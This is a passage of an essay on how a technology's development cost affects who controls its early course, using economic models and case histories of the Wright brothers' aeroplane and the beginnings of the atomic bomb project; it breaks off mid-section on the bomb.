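# How the Cost of Developing a Technology Affects Who Controls Its Early Course

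## Why development cost might decide who is in control

A technology's development cost is what the party that completes it spends to get it working. One claim about history is that this cost largely determines who directs the technology in its first years. On this view, established institutions such as states and large firms set the early course of expensive technologies, while outsiders with unusual aims can set the course of cheap ones. The atomic bomb, which the United States government built at enormous expense, and the aeroplane, which two bicycle makers flew first, both fit the claim. Two famous cases are weak evidence, though, and some technologies passed from one kind of owner to another as their costs changed.

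The people who first get a technology working make decisions that later users inherit. They may be officials accountable to a legislature or a few enthusiasts with no formal oversight. If cost influences which of these groups develops a technology first, then a fall in cost can change who makes those decisions, and a cost forecast gives a rough idea of who will make them.

### The claim and its terms

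Development cost is the cost of showing that a technology works (demonstration cost) plus the cost of making it large, reliable or numerous enough to matter (scale-up cost). It excludes what people later pay to copy or use the finished technology. If a firm spends a billion dollars on a medicine that a rival can then copy for a few million, the development cost is the billion. Scale-up can cost far more than demonstration. A chemist can show on a modest grant that a compound kills bacteria in a dish, but the later trials and factory cost vastly more. Different people often pay for the two stages, so an outsider who could afford the demonstration may no longer be in charge when scale-up begins.

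A technology's early trajectory means the first choices about its design, purpose, safeguards and ownership, made before it comes into wide use. The economist Giovanni Dosi wrote in 1982 of "technological trajectories", the structured paths along which technologies improve. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) argues that the decisions of startup founders shape these paths. It compares Better Place and Tesla, two electric-car companies of the late 2000s that both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. Tesla began with an expensive sports car, whose buyers cared little about price, and kept working on the battery.

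Control is the power to make most of the important decisions about a technology's development and first use. An inventor does not necessarily have this power. For example, an engineer in a government laboratory may design the crucial component but have no say in whether anyone builds the device or for what purpose.

An established institution is a state, armed service, large firm or leading university that already has money and authority when the technology appears. An outsider is a person or group that enters the field without such an institution's mandate, credentials or usual motives. A patron is whoever pays for an outsider's work and can attach conditions to the money.

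Any test of the claim has to class outsiders by their position when they enter the field. Successful outsiders acquire staff, government contracts and a reputation, and twenty years later they may run the largest firm in the industry. A historian who classed them by what they became would find that established institutions control nearly every important technology, even if outsiders had developed many of them, because success makes outsiders part of the establishment. Classing them at entry avoids this circular reasoning, but some cases are still hard to classify, such as a professor with full credentials and eccentric aims, or a founder who is new to one industry and already powerful in another.

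The claim is also stronger for expensive technologies than for cheap ones. High cost is supposed to keep outsiders from control, so even one outsider who steers a very expensive technology counts directly against the claim. Low cost is only supposed to make it possible for outsiders to gain control, so the claim can still hold if an institution controls a cheap technology. But if institutions control most of the cheap ones too, cost explains little.

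### Counting the parties who could act

The simplest argument for the claim is that few parties can pay for an expensive project, and most of those that can are institutions. Suppose the number of parties that can afford a project is inversely proportional to its cost. If 1,000 parties could afford $10 million, then 100 could afford $100 million and 10 could afford $1 billion.

Suppose also that N parties are able to develop the technology, and that each independently has a probability p = 1% of choosing to. Each party holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

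| Development cost | Parties able to pay | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| $100 million | 100 | about 63% |
| $1 billion | 10 | about 10% |
| $10 billion | 1 | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the number of able parties were inversely proportional to the square root of cost, 100 could still afford the billion-dollar project, but only one could if the number were inversely proportional to the 1.5th power of cost. The result depends just as much on the assumption that parties decide independently. Parties that share the same advisers or fear the same law tend to hold back together, so a thousand of them may behave more like a dozen independent ones. The chance p probably also varies with wealth, since an organisation with a billion dollars to spend usually has a board or a parliament that can refuse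 a strange idea.

A longer list of able parties also changes what kind of party goes first. A thousand parties hold a wider range of opinions and aims than ten do, and the first mover tends to come from the extremes of that range. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this holds even when everyone means well. Suppose N agents all care only for the common good, and each can undertake some initiative without the others' consent. The initiative has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, an agent wrongly acts if its error exceeds −V*. That happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is again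 1 − (1 − p)^N. The paper uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which any one of many actors can act alone and the one most mistaken in favour of acting is likely to decide for all.

If agents' errors in estimating an initiative's value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its true value is −1, a single agent will wrongly undertake it about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about one half. Development cost could produce larger differences in the number of agents, which would have larger effects. If the true value is −3, a single agent would misjudge the initiative only once in about 740 cases. The chance that somebody undertakes it is then 1.3% among ten agents and 74% among a thousand.

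Most of the historical examples that Bostrom and colleagues give are cheap acts. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, which many others could have done and had not, and their descendants ruined large stretches of farmland. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, a secret that probably only four governments held and that each had decided to keep. The relevant cost is that of the particular act, which can be far below the cost of the technology. A magazine could afford to describe the bomb, although only a rich state could build one. The same worry arises in solar geoengineering, where a "free driver" is a single party that can afford to set the temperature for everyone.

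Agents who know of the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Under one set of assumptions in the same paper, each of four agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 1 instead of 0. To set this threshold, an agent needs some idea of how many others could act, which is hard to know for a cheap technique.

The claim about control doesn't depend on whether the curse has done harm on balance. It needs only the premise that many possible actors make an unusual first mover likely, whether that person does good, as Semmelweis did, or harm, as Thomas Austin did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks whom institutions tried to suppress began much of what people now regard as progress, though they add that the successes may be easier to remember. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that lone actors already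 face punishment, tribal loyalty, lack of funds and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, so a further norm of conformity would mostly slow progress.

The model also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic party decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. An expensive project that depends on several patrons is close to this situation, because any of them can end it by withdrawing. High cost therefore means that fewer parties can start a project and more can stop it.

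### What patrons do with their money

An outsider who lacks the money can look for a backer, but Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why one is hard to find. Nobody can perfectly predict the result of research from the effort that goes into it, and fully insuring inventors against failure would give them much less reason to succeed. Arrow therefore expected private economies to spend too little on risky invention. The best private remedy he found was the large corporation, which insures itself by running many projects that are each small relative to its revenue. Governments bear risk better than firms do. Under a cost-plus contract, for instance, a military customer pays whatever the work costs, plus a fee.

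Both arrangements favour established institutions because they can better absorb the loss if a project fails. A firm with revenue of $5 billion and an inventor with a fortune of $50 million can both pay for a $50 million project, but failure would cost the inventor the entire fortune and the firm the equivalent of 1% of its revenue.

Arrow also described a difficulty in selling ideas. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. He thought that buyers might rely instead on the average value of similar information in the past. If patrons behave like Arrow's buyers, outsiders are at a disadvantage. A cautious patron will rely on track record and credentials, which outsiders usually lack, while a patron who asks for details may learn enough to go on alone. Legal property rights in the idea help, but as Arrow noted,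 no law can make something so intangible wholly private.

A patron that agrees to pay still has its own purposes. It can choose the one of the outsider's several plans that serves those purposes, and make the next payment depend on progress in that direction. It also has a further reason to interfere because, according to Arrow's argument about incentives, a patron has to supervise more as it takes over more of the risk.

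Commitments of this kind can outlast their usefulness. Better Place attracted more than $1 billion of investment, formed partnerships with carmakers and financed battery-swapping stations across Israel, but drivers bought fewer than 1,500 of the cars. Batteries were improving quickly by then (lithium-ion costs fell 90% between 2010 and 2018), but the company could not abandon the approach it had built everything around, and it went into liquidation in 2013. Gans and colleagues treat this as a lesson in strategy. It also bears on the cost of large projects, because the partnerships and stations that made the scheme possible also made it hard to change. However, Better Place was a new company that raised a billion dollars for an untried idea, which one would not expect from simply counting rich parties.

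### Why an established firm might stand aside

The argument so far assumes that institutions able to pay for development will also want to. Economists have long disagreed about this, and Joseph Schumpeter made arguments for both sides. His 1934 work is the standard source for the view that new entrants overtake old firms that have become bureaucratic and slow. His 1942 book is the source for the opposite view, that large firms have the advantage because they have built up laboratories and research experience. Baker (2007) describes the later debate, in which Schumpeter is associated with the view that monopoly favours innovation and Arrow with the view that competition does.

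Arrow's reason is the replacement effect. A monopolist already earns profits from the old technology, and a new one partly replaces them, so the monopolist gains less than a newcomer would. *Product Innovation Incentives* gives the clearest case, a "drastic" innovation, which makes the old technology irrelevant. In an invented example, an established firm earns $80 million from an old product, and a new product would earn its sole seller $100 million and cost $30 million to develop. A newcomer would gain $70 million after the development cost, so it goes ahead. The established firm's earnings would rise by only $20 million, which is less than the development cost, so it does nothing if it feels safe from newcomers.

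Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an established firm is seldom so safe from entry. If the example is changed so that the new product would share the market with the old one, the newcomer might earn $40 million and the established firm $35 million. If the established firm develops the product itself, it keeps the whole $100 million. Pre-emption is then worth $65 million to the established firm, while entry is worth $40 million to the newcomer. The established firm therefore has the stronger incentive, even if it is rather worse at research. Kiedaisch finds a similar reversal in a model of repeated innovation, where leaders have the weaker incentive when no entrant threatens them but profit from pre-empting when entry is free.

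A high enough development cost can deter both the newcomer and the established firm. If the cost in the second version rises from $30 million to $50 million, the newcomer, who can hope for only $40 million, stays away. Without that threat, the established firm again stands to gain only $20 million from replacing its own product, so it stays away too. The technology then remains undeveloped unless a state or an enthusiast with no interest in profit takes it up.

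Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the pre-emption argument depends on the assumption that patents cannot be transferred. If owners can sell their patents, the more efficient developer always wins the race, and one party then buys out the other. Salant saw no more reason to expect the buyer to be the established firm than the newcomer. Control can then depend on a negotiation that takes place after the development money is spent.

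The business scholar Clayton Christensen gave the best-known account of established firms that fail to act. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) he described well-run companies that listened to their main customers and so neglected cheaper, cruder products. These products first sold in markets too small to interest a large company, where newcomers improved them until they were good enough for everyone. His main example was the computer disk drive, which shrank through five sizes, from 14 inches across to 2.5.

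In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) measured how much each motive contributed to established disk drive makers' delay in adopting a new drive size. Annual trade reports covering 178 firms showed that only about half of the established makers ever adopted a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami estimated a model in which firms decide each year whether to enter, leave, wait or adopt the new drive, then re-ran it with each motive removed in turn. Established firms' reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51% of the delay, even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt the newcomers and could innovate more cheaply. The percentage comes from a draft, the final version of which was published in 2017, and it describes only one industry. Still, the finding complicates any simple link between money and control, because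 the firms best able to pay for the new technology were the ones that waited.

Even so, the disk-drive newcomers were outsiders only in a limited sense, since they were companies that wanted to sell disk drives at a profit. Christensen's argument explains how a new firm can displace an old one, but it gives much less reason to expect that someone with strange goals will end up in charge.

### Why the first choices might last

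Early control matters largely because later users often cannot easily reverse what the first developers chose. One explanation is lock-in, the state in which early choices have become too costly to reverse. The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how lock-in comes about. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) restates and extends that model.

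Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others B. Each buyer also benefits from every earlier buyer who made the same choice, because a common product has more accessories, repairers and people to share with. For a buyer who prefers B, let the inherent worth of the two technologies be a and b, let s be the benefit from each earlier adopter, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of earlier adopters. This buyer will nevertheless choose A when

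a + s·n_A > b + s·n_B.

If B is worth 10 points more to such buyers and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the condition holds as soon as A is more than 100 adopters ahead. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and its lead can only grow. Which technology gets the lead can depend on which buyers happen to arrive first. Arthur's example was the video recorder. Past a certain point, shops stocked only VHS tapes, whatever customers thought of Betamax. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff report simulations in which even changing the strength of the benefits from earlier adopters by several orders of magnitude usually failed to undo a lock-in.

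The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of Arthur's mechanism. The QWERTY layout kept mechanical keys from jamming, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Other economists dispute that this outcome was irrational, arguing that a market would have moved to a clearly better layout if one had been worth the cost of switching. The dispute is about how much harm the mechanism does rather than whether it exists.

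The American historian Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, momentum, by studying very large systems. An airline industry, for example, needs aircraft, suitable airports, trained pilots and mechanics, and rules for sharing the air. According to the essay *Momentum*, which explains his theory, the early technical choices in such a system shape the culture of the organisations that run it, and those organisations then stop considering alternatives. In the United States, private cars encouraged distant suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, so people cannot go back to the dense cities that trams and buses had served well. Momentum builds as people spend money on scale. The choices made in a cheap demonstration may therefore remain open to change for some time, and whoever pays for scale-up may do more to fix a technology's course than whoever first made it work.

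David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (Bresnahan 2010) gives an economic reason for this early ignorance. An inventor usually knows what the invention will cost and who nearby will want it. Only people in distant industries could know what they might do with it, and they may not know either. They discover their use for it once it is on sale, which is also when Arthur's buyers begin to accumulate.

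However, many early choices do not last. VHS beat Betamax and then disappeared too. Generations of disk drives were replaced within a decade or two, and most of the firms that stayed with an old size disappeared with it. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a lock-in between a technology and its market can break when another force, such as political decision-making, starts to act on both. Developers can also change course themselves while a project is small. Seth (2019), in *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, describes a telephone-based community news service that his team launched in rural India in 2012, with firm ideas about how it would help. The team had designed and owned the service from the start, but some of the volunteers who ran it locally steered it towards their own interests, even discouraging callers from contributing folk songs and poetry. The team had to reorganise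 the volunteers before the service served its purpose. Early control matters most where later change would require many people to act together, or where the harm is irreversible, as with the rabbits.

### Restating past costs

Comparing development costs a century apart requires a common measure. Adjusting only for inflation tends to make old projects look small, because economies have also grown, along with the budgets and fortunes that might have paid for the work. Share-of-GDP cost restates a past cost as the amount that would be the same share of GDP today.

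The share-of-GDP cost of a project that lasts several years is found by adding up each year's spending as a share of that year's GDP, then multiplying the total by GDP today. Suppose a project cost $2 million in a year when GDP was $40 billion, and $3 million in a later year when GDP was $60 billion. Each year's spending was 0.005% of GDP, for a total of 0.01%. If GDP today is $20 trillion, the share-of-GDP cost is $2 billion. If prices have risen twentyfold since the project, its ordinary inflation-adjusted cost is $100 million, a twentieth as much.

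Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The $100 million approximates what the project's inputs would cost at today's prices. The $2 billion reflects the project's cost relative to the economy of its time, so it better indicates how many parties could have afforded it. It is still only a guide, because it ignores how unequally people held wealth in either period and depends on which economy is used. The same laboratory takes up a far larger share of a small country's output than of a large one's. If an inventor spent his own savings, it is more useful to compare the cost with his income than with the nation's.

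### What else could produce the pattern

Institutions could end up controlling expensive technologies for reasons that have little to do with expense. The most obvious is war. A government at war spends freely and also takes command of research, so high cost and state control appear together, although in peacetime the same government might have left the work to private firms or not done it at all. Secrecy can also shut out outsiders who have plenty of money, as can scarce materials when one party holds the supply and will not sell at any price.

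Factors other than cost could give institutions control of cheap technologies. A technique may need little equipment but many years of training, and if only universities and large firms provide that training, the people who can use it will be credentialed insiders. A licence requirement, a patent or a ban can give the decisive power to a body that spent nothing on development, and a government can tax a new technology or take it over once its value is clear. The most useful evidence comes from technologies whose cost changed greatly while these other conditions stayed roughly the same, and from episodes in which outsiders and institutions worked on the same problem at the same time with very different budgets.

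The pooling of money also weakens the claim. Arrow observed that shareholders can limit their risk by taking a small part of each of many ventures. A thousand investors with $1 million apiece can pay for a billion-dollar project that none of them could attempt alone, and the person who brings them together need not be rich or hold any office. Where investors pool money readily, the number of parties able to meet a given cost depends on who can persuade investors, and the 1/C rule may greatly underestimate that number. Whether the investors constrain an outsider who leads such a project depends on the votes attached to their shares and on how soon the project needs more money from them.

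## The aeroplane: two bicycle makers against a funded institution, 1896–1917

Around 1900, an established institution and two outsiders were both working on powered flight, with very different budgets. Samuel Langley, a physicist, headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. In May 1896 he flew a steam-driven model, too small to carry a person, for longer than the few seconds that earlier machines had managed. That summer Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, died in a crash. News of his death revived a childhood interest in flying for Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made and sold bicycles in Dayton, Ohio.

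Langley and Manly recall in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II*, which the Smithsonian issued in 1911, that most people had thought flying machines a subject for charlatans. But Langley was an insider, and his standing won him a patron. President McKinley saw the flying machine as a possible weapon, and in 1898 the War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification agreed to pay for one that could carry a man. Under the terms Langley proposed, he would choose the workshop, staff and materials, and keep all rights to his results.

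### What each side spent

The Army paid Langley $50,000 in two instalments. He had used it up nearly two years before his last trial, and then turned to Smithsonian money, including gifts from Alexander Graham Bell. The Wrights paid for everything themselves. Orville later recalled a total of about $1,000, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*. That was the price of 15 to 33 of the brothers' own bicycles.

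By rough estimates, American output was between $20 billion and $25 billion a year at the time, and it is about $30 trillion now. At the same share of output today, the Wrights' work would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million, and the Army's grant would be $60 million to $75 million. Adjusting only for prices gives much smaller sums, about $20,000 and $1.07 million in 2002 dollars.

Both figures for the Wrights leave out their labour. Financial History (2017) puts Langley's payroll in late 1900 at $800 a month, for a staff that included seven machinists and three carpenters, or about $80 a man. At that wage, two men working full time from October 1900 to December 1903 would have earned about $6,000. Including that sum would reduce the ratio of the Army's grant to the Wrights' costs from fifty to one to about seven to one. But the brothers' shop supported them, so they never had to persuade a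 patron to pay for their time.

### Why the Wrights needed so little

Most of the Wrights' saving came from the order in which they tackled the problems. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe two schools of experimenters. Langley and the inventor Hiram Maxim concentrated on power, while Lilienthal and the American engineer Octave Chanute concentrated on gliding. The brothers preferred gliding, partly out of impatience at the "wasteful extravagance" of putting costly machinery on wings that nobody could manage. Maxim had spent $100,000 of his own and others' money before giving up, and Clément Ader's machine, funded by the French government, had failed.

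Earlier designers had mostly tried to make a machine balance itself, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. Such machines rocked from side to side and worked well only in calm air. Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body, but the forces on a larger machine are greater while the pilot's weight stays the same. The Wrights let the pilot twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle. That side gained lift and rose. Because the force came from the wind, the method would work on a machine of any size.

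In free flight the steeper wing also met more resistance, which slowed it and swung the machine the wrong way. A fixed fin at the back made the problem worse. The brothers eventually replaced it with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing twisting. With a horizontal rudder in front to raise or lower the nose, the pilot could now control the machine about all three axes.

The Wrights could test almost all of this without an engine. In 1900 they flew their first glider mainly as a kite, working its levers by cords from the ground. Their larger 1901 glider lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure predicted, so they built a small wind tunnel at home and tested nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides in a new machine at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where the wind was strong and the sand softened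 landings. They then used their own tables to design propellers, which by their account turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

The forum essay *Two Kinds of Technology Change* attributes the Wrights' success to their ability to test many designs quickly. The work was still dangerous, and both Lilienthal and the British experimenter Percy Pilcher died after glider crashes. But when a design failed, the brothers lost little more than wood, cloth and some weeks of work.

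### Why Langley's money bought so few trials

Langley could have started with gliders too. His chief assistant, Charles Manly, describes gliding in the memoir as one of two well-defined ways to develop a flying machine. Langley instead chose to enlarge a self-balancing model that had already flown. The full-sized machine had to be about four times as long, which gave it 16 times the wing area. Scaling up every part would have made it 64 times as heavy, so the team had to find lighter materials and new structural forms.

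Langley's team also needed an engine that nobody sold. A New York builder promised a 12-horsepower engine by the end of February 1899 but could not make it work properly. The team then designed its own, which weighed 120 pounds and produced more than 50 horsepower, a remarkable result for the time. Langley flew models in the meantime, but the full-sized machine was not ready until July 1903.

Each launch then required a catapult on a house-boat in the Potomac River, a tug, a crew of workmen and good weather. On 7 October 1903 a post under the machine caught on the launching car, and the machine plunged into the water about 50 yards from the boat with Manly aboard. Repairs lasted until mid-November. On 8 December the team found a tug only late in the day, but funds were so low that Manly decided to go ahead in gusty wind and near darkness, among blocks of ice. The tail seems to have dragged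 on the track. The machine reared up to vertical and fell on its back, trapping Manly underwater until he tore himself out of his jacket.

Nine days later, on 17 December, the Wrights made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk. The first lasted 12 seconds. The last covered 852 feet over the ground in 59 seconds, against a strong wind.

Langley's Army grant works out to $25,000 for each of his two full-sized launches, while the Wrights' whole budget works out to about a dollar for each glide they made in 1902. The comparison is crude, because Langley's money also paid for the engine and the models, but it shows how little practice his method allowed. He had expected several trials to fail before one succeeded, and he ran out of money after two.

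Manly blamed the launching gear for both failures, and the Army's observer agreed that neither attempt had tested the machine in free flight. But a clean launch might only have exposed the machine's poor controls, which Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* describes as so primitive that Manly would have been little more than a passenger.

Langley had asked for another $25,000 in September 1903, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*, but the Army refused after his second failure. The Board later admitted that it stopped largely because of hostile opinion in Congress and elsewhere. One newspaper had joked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the machine would have flown if he had launched it upside down. Manly found rich men who would pay in return for commercial rights, but Langley refused to profit from his science. The Wrights had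 no patron whom bad publicity could drive away. When they invited reporters to see a new machine in the spring of 1904, it slid off the end of its track without rising. The reporters lost interest, but the brothers carried on.

### How much the Wrights borrowed

The Wrights had a good deal of help, which the popular story of two isolated mechanics leaves out. They read Chanute's history of flying machines, Langley's own *Experiments in Aerodynamics* and Smithsonian pamphlets that included articles by Lilienthal. They chose Kitty Hawk from a US Weather Bureau table of wind speeds. Chanute spent several weeks at their camp during their experiments of 1901 to 1903, and the double-decker wing they learned to twist came from earlier designers, including him.

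The figure of $1,000 leaves out what Langley, Lilienthal and Chanute had spent to learn what the Wrights could read for the price of a few books. Some of the published data was wrong, and after two years of experiment the brothers stopped trusting it. They still thought the reading worthwhile, because it had helped them avoid hopeless approaches. The open literature let outsiders start with most of what the field already knew, and without it the problem might have been beyond a bicycle shop's budget.

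### The Army becomes a customer

Lancaster (2026) points out in *The Wright Brothers built this plane* that the 1903 machine was a demonstration, and that the Wrights took another two years to make a practical aeroplane. In 1905 they twice offered their invention to the US government. Both offers reached the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which had paid for Langley's machine. The Board treated the offers as requests for development money and declined to act until somebody showed it a working machine.

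The Wrights received their American patent in May 1906, but ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine* reports that officials and investors showed only nominal interest over the next two years. The Army's Signal Corps signed a contract in February 1908 for a two-seat machine at $25,000. Trials began that year at Fort Myer, Virginia, stopped after a crash killed a passenger, and led to a purchase in 1909. The Army had refused to pay for the risky stage, which the brothers completed without its help.

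The Wright brothers did not keep control of their business for long. In November 1909 a group of investors that included Cornelius Vanderbilt put $1 million into a new Wright Company. The brothers sold the company their patent for $100,000, 40% of the shares and a 10% royalty on each aircraft sold. Wilbur died in 1912, and Orville sold his interest in 1915. The company merged with another manufacturer the next year to form Wright-Martin.

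### The patent fight and the 1917 pool

The patent gave the Wrights a claim on other people's designs. IPWatchdog's *A Poor History of Wright Brothers Concludes they were Patent Trolls* (2018) quotes its text, which covered any construction that varied the angles of the two wing edges in opposite directions. That could include ailerons, the small hinged surfaces that other builders used instead of twisting the wings. In August 1909 the Wrights sued the company of Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle-engine maker who had entered aviation through a research group that Bell organised. Curtiss fought the case for years, and in 1914 he flew a modified version of Langley's machine, which helped his argument that a craft capable of flight had existed before the Wrights'.

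Historians disagree about how much the litigation held back American aviation. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that it stopped nobody from building aircraft and that officials invented the problem to obtain patents cheaply. A summary of their case, Oxford University Press's *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), adds that the Wrights licensed early and never used their court victory to halt Curtiss's production. In reply, Matt Levy, a former patent counsel for a computer-industry association, cites a 1914 newspaper report that aviation had been "dormant" since the ruling for Wright and that people in the industry were afraid to move. Both accounts may be partly right, since a legal threat can discourage investment without closing a factory. Neither denies that the government decided how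 the dispute ended.

In March 1917, the month before the United States entered the First World War, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed a patent pool in which manufacturers would share their patents for a small fixed charge. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that Wright-Martin wanted a 5% royalty, while the government offered 1.25%, promised large orders and threatened to take the patents if the companies refused. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and received contracts worth millions of dollars. Katznelson and Howells report that the royalty to the holder of the Wright patent fell to 1%.

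The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the patent pool, was formed on 24 July 1917 and soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. On the same day, President Wilson signed an act that gave military aviation $640 million. Katznelson and Howells suspect that the pool weakened innovation, because patenting declined and sales hardly grew over the next decade. The end of the war and a glut of surplus aircraft could explain much of that.

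### What lasted from the Wrights' choices

The Wrights' most lasting decision was three-axis control. Pilots still raise and lower the nose, bank the wings and turn the rudder, although ailerons soon replaced the wing-twisting the Wrights used to bank. The 1903 machine had its elevator in front and its propellers behind the wings, and it took off from a track, but within about a decade most designers had moved the elevator to the back and the propeller to the front, and had added wheels. The licensing terms lasted until the government rewrote them in 1917.

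Without the Wrights, somebody else would probably have flown within a few years. Manly reports that in the summer of 1907 the French builder Louis Blériot flew more than 100 metres at a time in a machine with Langley's wing arrangement. Blériot balanced by moving his body, as Lilienthal had done, until a colleague urged him to fit an elevator. This suggests that good control might have taken longer without the Wrights. The brothers therefore started the aeroplane's technical course and also set an important part of it, the approach to control.

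The Wright brothers had much less influence over what people used aeroplanes for. They had begun flying as a sport, though they soon looked to armies as customers. In October 1917 Orville expected aerial scouting to help end war. After the atomic bombings of 1945, he wrote that he no longer knew whether even the aeroplane and the bomb together could do so. By then states had long been deciding how many military aircraft to build and how to use them, so whether the aeroplane counts as free of government control depends heavily on the date chosen.

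The cost of scaling up helps to explain why the outsiders lost control, since no bicycle shop could have financed a wartime air fleet. The war also helps to explain it, but not the first transfer of control, because investors acquired most of the Wright Company in 1909, in peacetime. They did so with a thousand times as much money as the brothers had needed to fly.

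## The atomic bomb: refugee physicists and a two-billion-dollar state project, 1938–1946

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Their apparatus fitted on a laboratory table. By the end of 1945 the United States government had spent nearly $2 billion on turning the discovery, nuclear fission, into a bomb. A few physicists, many of them refugees from fascist Europe, had first pressed governments to take the idea seriously, but by the time the bomb was ready they had almost no say in what happened to it.

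### An attempt to keep fission secret

A bomb would need a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases enough neutrons to split others. In early 1939 only two groups were running experiments that could show whether this was possible. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris, and the other, at Columbia University in New York, included the Italian Nobel laureate Enrico Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Fermi had a post, but Szilard was an outsider. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes him as having neither a job nor a home that year, although he had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years.

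Szilard feared a German bomb and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, they would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", though he later agreed to accept the majority's view. Leading British physicists promised to cooperate, and so did a rival American team. Joliot refused in April 1939. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would comply. He had also seen American press reports suggesting that the main facts were already out.

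Joliot's team then published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Weart credits this paper with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Publishing costs almost nothing, so one laboratory could make such findings public whatever the others chose to do, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

The physicists' second attempt to withhold fission results succeeded. In April 1940 an American admiral told Szilard that scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary, but the government would do nothing. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to let a committee of scientists review papers on fission before publication. Columbia had already held back Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor.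 Later that year German scientists mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. While the research was still cheap, a few scientists who held no government office could make decisions that affected what states were able to do.

### From a $6,000 grant to a presidential decision

The Columbia physicists were also looking for a patron. Fermi briefed the Navy in March 1939, but it offered only polite interest. Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about German nuclear research and asked Albert Einstein to sign it. Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not Szilard, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to the president that autumn, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards.

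The first money came in February 1940, when the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, reports that Columbia received a $40,000 contract that November. A year later the government had approved 16 projects totaling about $300,000. As the same share of today's output, the first grant would be about $1.7 million, a little more than the Wrights' work cost. The $300,000 would be about $70 million, close to the Army's grant to Langley.

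The refugees lost their official position when the project had spent only a few thousand dollars, so cost cannot explain their exclusion. Szilard and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, attended the committee's first meeting in October 1939, and a memorandum by Szilard seems to have guided the discussion. When the government reorganised the committee in June 1940, it left out all three, and Fermi too. Officials were uneasy about spending public money on the advice of recent immigrants. The refugees continued as researchers, and Breit often consulted Wigner and Teller.

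In Britain, too, refugees made the crucial early argument. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, Frisch and Peierls (1940) proposed separating out uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of it. They had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but they called it "certainly not prohibitive". The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) judged a bomb practicable and put the cost of a separation plant at about £5 million, then worth about $20 million.

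The committee also noted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. An explosion requires more than a critical amount of material, and producing that much would take a great deal of time and money. The Wrights had solved control with gliders before they built an engine, but the bomb's developers had no comparable shortcut. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a chain reaction in a reactor in December 1942, but showing that a bomb worked still required industrial plants. Most of the bomb's scale-up cost was therefore part of its demonstration cost.

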